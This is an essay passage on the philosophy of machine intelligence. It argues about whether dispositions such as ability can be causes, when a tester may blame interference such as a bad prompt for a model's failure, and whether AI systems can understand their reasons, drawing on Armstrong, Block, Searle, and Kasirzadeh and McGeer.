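Philosophers who accept that permanent conditions can be causes still disagree about whether dispositions can be. Armstrong identified the fragility of a vase with its microscopic structure, so if the structure causes the vase to break, its fragility does too. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued that the fragility is distinct from the structure and that only the structure causes the vase to break. *The Material Mind* rejects both sides' assumption that only microscopic properties can be causes, and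 argues that a disposition can be distinct from its basis and still help to cause its manifestation.

If Prior, Pargetter and Jackson are right, a model's weights, rather than its ability, cause its correct answers. We could still use the ability to predict its answers, just as we can use a falling barometer reading to predict a storm that the reading doesn't cause.

If we call a machine intelligent just because it solved some problems, we have only renamed the result. But if we estimate its ability, we can predict how often it will solve harder problems, and we may turn out to be wrong. Researchers have already used ratings of what questions require to predict models' results on new questions. We could not make such predictions from a dormitive virtue if our only evidence for it was the sleep it was meant to explain.

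We could still make such an estimate empty by insisting, whenever a machine does worse than predicted, that it has the ability and something interfered. *The Material Mind* shows that this excuse is legitimate only when there is independent evidence of the interference. Objects usually fall a little less far than the law of free fall predicts, but we have other ways to detect the air resistance that slows them. According to the phlogiston theory, burning things lose a substance called phlogiston, so they should get lighter. When the products of burning turned out to be heavier, the theory could be saved only by giving phlogiston a negative mass, for which there was no other evidence. Testers who blame a bad prompt for a model's failure likewise need independent evidence, such as success with a better prompt.

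### Understanding

These arguments don't settle whether a machine with the right abilities also understands what it is doing. The person who memorised Chinese replies doesn't understand them, so sensible replies alone don't guarantee understanding. Block uses "richness" for what the table lacks, but he doesn't say how much of it a system needs, or whether it would be enough for understanding. John Searle argued that no system could be intelligent merely by manipulating symbols. Shieber doesn't try to answer him, and calls the claim an article of faith that is too vague to argue against. Block thinks that some symbol-manipulating systems would be intelligent.

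Kasirzadeh and McGeer come closest to saying what understanding would add. On their view, skilled people recognise features of a situation as reasons for acting, and can explain their actions by citing those reasons. They ask whether a program that gets better at a game understands why one strategy works better than another, or is only adjusting its play to get more reward. They leave the question open, but find it plausible that the difference is one of degree, and that a system sensitive enough to its circumstances would have to represent its reasons explicitly. They think such a system would be responsible for its actions in a basic sense, though not yet morally responsible.

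We could test part of this with counterfactuals. Suppose a chess program moves its king to safety early, and we change the rules so that losing the king no longer matters. A player who understood the reason for the move would stop making it as soon as she heard the new rule. If the program stopped only after losing thousands of games, we would have some evidence that it hadn't grasped the reason. If it stopped at once and could explain why, Kasirzadeh and McGeer would have stronger grounds to call it responsive to reasons, but Searle would still deny that it understood.
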